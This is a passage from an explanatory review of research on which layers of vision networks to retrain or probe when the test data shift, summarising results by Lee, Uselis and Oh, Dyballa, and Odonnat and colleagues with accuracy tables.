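When the network was trained with SGD, retraining the first layer worked best, which Lee and colleagues attribute to differences in lighting between hospitals. A network trained with AdamW was more accurate on the new hospital, even before retraining, than any of the retrained SGD networks, and the choice of layer hardly mattered. So how much a layer needs retraining can depend on how the network was trained as well as on the shift.

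The shift still matters when the architecture stays the same. FMoW contains satellite images from five regions of the world, and the target set was African images from different years than the training images. Retraining the last three blocks worked best for both optimizers, raising accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9% with SGD and from 41.7% to 46.1% with AdamW. The retraining used only 62 labelled images, so this result is less certain than the ones above.

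All these experiments used labels from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues also adapted networks without labels using MEMO, which makes altered copies of a test image and adjusts the weights so that the average prediction over the copies becomes more confident. On CIFAR-10-C, adapting the first two layers and keeping the weight changes from one image to the next raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%. Adapting the whole network this way gave 69.7%, and adapting the final classifier had no effect. But when the researchers reset the network after every image, adapting the whole network worked best, at 71.7%.

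### Where to retrain and where to read

The best layer to retrain can be far from the best layer to read the class from. Uselis and Oh froze all layers and attached a new classifier to one of them, so their results show where the class is easiest to read.

| Test | Best part to retrain | Best layer to read from | Last-layer features, classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | First of three blocks (82.8%) | Stage 3 of four (75.7%) | 70.3% |
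| CelebA | Final classifier (86.2%) | A layer before the last-layer features (89.7%) | 88.6% |

The percentages come from different networks and different numbers of labelled images, so the positions matter more than the differences between columns.

A layer is good for reading out the class if the network has turned the image into features that show the class by that layer. A layer is good to retrain if the later layers can use its corrected output. For example, the first block detects only simple patterns, so its output is a poor basis for recognizing a cat in a noisy image. But if retraining makes its output on noisy images resemble its old output on clean ones, the later blocks can recognize the cat as before.

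In the ResNet-18 that Uselis and Oh used, the last convolutional blocks made corrupted CIFAR-10-C images harder to classify. In the ResNet-26, the later blocks worked well on corrupted images with their weights unchanged, once the first block had been adapted. The later blocks probably worsen the effect of the corruption when they receive unfamiliar input, but they don't have to be retrained to classify corrupted images.

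The two answers are closer on CelebA, where the final classifier was the best part to retrain, but a new classifier on an earlier layer was about 1 point better than one on the last-layer features. These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues never attached a classifier to an earlier layer. As in Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining experiments, a target set of only a few hundred images also favoured the final classifier, which has few weights to fit. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of freezing layers to scarce data, and on CIFAR-10-C, the advantage of retraining only the first block over retraining the whole network shrank as they added images.

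They also tried to choose the layers automatically. Their best method computes, for each set of weights $\theta$ with gradient $g$, the ratio

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

and gives higher learning rates to weights with a higher ratio. It matched or beat retraining the whole network on all seven data sets, but on six of them it did worse than the best single part. On CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for the final classifier alone. The gradients come from labelled target images, so the method cannot choose a layer for a domain that the developer has never seen.

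### Unseen classes in six architectures

In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) held the data constant and varied the architecture. They took six networks with ImageNet weights, fine-tuned each on 15 classes and measured how well every layer separated five other classes. They repeated this for two datasets: CIFAR-100, where the unseen classes were kinds of flower, and Chinese calligraphy, where the class is the artist who drew the character.

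Their main measure needs no labels to form the groups. For each layer, an algorithm called K-means sorts the images into five clusters of nearby feature vectors. With $K$ for the cluster and $Y$ for the true class of an image, the score is the normalized mutual information

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(K;Y)}{H(K)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a single quantity in bits. The score is 1 if the clusters match the classes exactly and 0 if they are unrelated to them. Dyballa and colleagues also counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours share its class, and trained linear probes on 500 images of the unseen classes.

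Clustering can fail where a linear probe succeeds. Suppose a layer stores the animal $y$ (cat or dog) and the ground $d$ (grass or snow) as $(y,\,2d)$, with all four combinations equally common. Changing the ground moves the vector twice as far as changing the animal, so K-means with two clusters separates grass from snow. The clustering score for cats and dogs is then 0, although a linear probe would classify them perfectly.

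For the CIFAR-100 networks, the scores at the best layer were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy on training classes | Clustering score, unseen classes | Linear probe, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 97% | 0.26 | 90% |
| PoolFormer | 93% | 0.22 | 83% |
| Pyramid ViT | 92% | 0.21 | 82% |
| CvT | 95% | 0.15 | 80% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 0.15 | 80% |
| Swin | 95% | 0.04 | 67% |

ConvNeXt V2 is the only fully convolutional network of the six. CvT combines attention with convolutions, and PoolFormer has a transformer's general structure but no attention.

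The best depth varied between networks. ViT separated the unseen classes best at a layer less than a third of the way through. Pyramid ViT and PoolFormer also did best at an intermediate layer, while Swin did best in its final stage. Each network's best layer was usually the same on both data sets, and Dyballa and colleagues conclude that the pattern follows from the architecture.

Two data sets are limited evidence for that conclusion, and both tests involved the same kind of change, from 15 known classes to five new ones. Uselis and Oh found that the best layer often differed between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C even when the architecture was the same. The networks for these two data sets had learned different numbers of classes, and the number of classes was the most important variable in earlier experiments on the tunnel effect. Architecture may therefore determine the best layer only while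 the training task and the shift stay similar.

### Vision transformers before and after fine-tuning

In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat and colleagues tested whether the last layers do worse because later data differ from the pretraining data. They used a ViT with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and 11 data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, five corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, clip art and sketches from DomainNet, and photographs of flowers and pets. For each data set, they fitted a linear probe to the output of each of the 12 blocks, first with the pretrained weights and then after fine-tuning the whole network on that data set.

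With the pretrained weights, the last layers were less accurate than the intermediate ones, and the gap widened as the shift grew. Among the block outputs, the best layer's accuracy was 96.6% on flowers, 92.1% on CIFAR-10, 59.8% on images with speckle noise and 33.0% on sketches. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose toward the end of the network and was highest in the final layers.

Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of the shift, so they ranked the data sets by accuracy after fine-tuning. This ranking is questionable because speckle noise makes an image harder for any network to recognize, so low accuracy could reflect difficulty as well as distance from ImageNet.

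The comparison before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem because the images stay the same. It also casts doubt on an earlier explanation. According to Odonnat and colleagues, a 2025 study by Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers were best only in a vision model with autoregressive pretraining, which learns to predict each part of an image from the parts before it. But that study tested the models on ImageNet, which was part of their pretraining data, so a decline in the last layers would be hard to see.

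The larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, covers 15 models with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Odonnat and colleagues compared the final block's output with the best of all positions in the network, including eight positions inside each block. The following results are for ViT and DINOv3 models with 307 million parameters. DINOv3 learned from many more images than ViT, and without labels.

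| Data set | ViT, final output | ViT, gain at best position | DINOv3, final output | DINOv3, gain at best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 1.2 points | 98.8% | 0.1 points |
| Clip art | 59.9% | 5.0 points | 85.1% | 0.3 points |
| Paintings | 61.0% | 6.7 points | 81.0% | 0.0 points |
| Sketches | 45.1% | 7.3 points | 77.4% | 1.4 points |
| Quickdraw (simple drawings) | 43.5% | 4.1 points | 61.0% | 7.0 points |

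With DINOv3, the gain nearly disappears for clip art, paintings and sketches. DINOv3's final output makes fewer errors, so there is less to correct, but the gain also shrinks as a share of those errors, from 13% to 6% for sketches and from 17% to zero for paintings. For Quickdraw, the gain grows instead, so more pretraining does not always make the final output sufficient.

Across all models and data sets, the gain rose with the average error of the final output (rank correlation 0.87). Part of this correlation is automatic, because there is little to gain when the final output makes almost no errors. The average gain was smaller for model families that had processed more pretraining data, while model size had no significant effect. Odonnat and colleagues caution that the families also differ in training objective, architecture and data quality, so these comparisons do not establish a cause.

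Much of the gain also came from changing the position within a block rather than moving to an earlier block. Using the best block's output recovered 32% of the possible gain on average. Using a fixed position, the activation inside the final block's feedforward network (the part that processes each patch separately), recovered 42%. The best position was in the final block more often than in any other. This activation usually has more values than the block's output, so a linear probe has more features to use. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the last layer's output than against the last layers as a whole.

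### Labelled probes and tasks that need position

Most of these probes were trained on labelled images from the data set they were tested on. In the smaller study, 80% of the sketches were available for fitting the probe and 20% for testing it. The results show where information about sketches is easiest to read, but not whether a classifier trained without labelled sketches would work at that layer.

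Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. As the corruption became stronger, the gain over the final output increased and the best position to probe moved to earlier layers. Finding that position still required measuring accuracy on the corrupted images, and they did not repeat the test with a change of style.

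In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya and colleagues at Meta also found the best features before the output. They trained a vision model to match images with text, and its intermediate layers held strong features for tasks such as classification, answering questions about images, tracking and estimating depth. Tracking and depth estimation depend on position, which the last layers may not need to keep to match an image with a caption. Like Head2Toe's gains on counting and distance, this result fits the view that last layers specialize in their training task, but it gives little evidence about whether those layers mix class features with domain features.

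### Architecture or training data

The last layers of a vision transformer can also perform worse than earlier ones, even though the model has no stack of convolutional filters that turns edges into textures and textures into objects. Convolutional composition therefore cannot be the only cause. Composition in a broader sense could still contribute, because attention combines information from different patches and later blocks build on the results of earlier ones.

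Architecture still affects how large the problem is and where it begins. In Uselis and Oh's experiments on CIFAR-10-C, moving to an earlier layer helped the ResNet more than the ViT. The best layers in Dyballa and colleagues' six networks were at very different depths. In convolutional networks, depth and early pooling affected the tunnel.

Fine-tuning moved the best layer to the end without changing the architecture, which suggests that the data the last layers learned from is an important factor in which layer is best. The result does not show which of the three diagnoses is right, because fine-tuning on sketches could separate class from style, restore class features that pretraining on photographs had discarded, or make existing features easier for a linear classifier to use. Fine-tuning also changed every block, so the improvement at the end may have begun in the early layers, as it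 did when Lee and colleagues retrained the first block on corrupted images.

Fine-tuning does not make the last layers better for everything either. Dyballa and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks, and in several of them an intermediate layer was still best for the unseen classes. During fine-tuning, the separation of these classes often stopped improving, and in most networks it declined at least once, even though accuracy on the training classes kept rising. The last layers seem to adapt to whatever data they learn from. If a network is trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, its last layers could become well suited to new images of those kinds without becoming suited to sketches.
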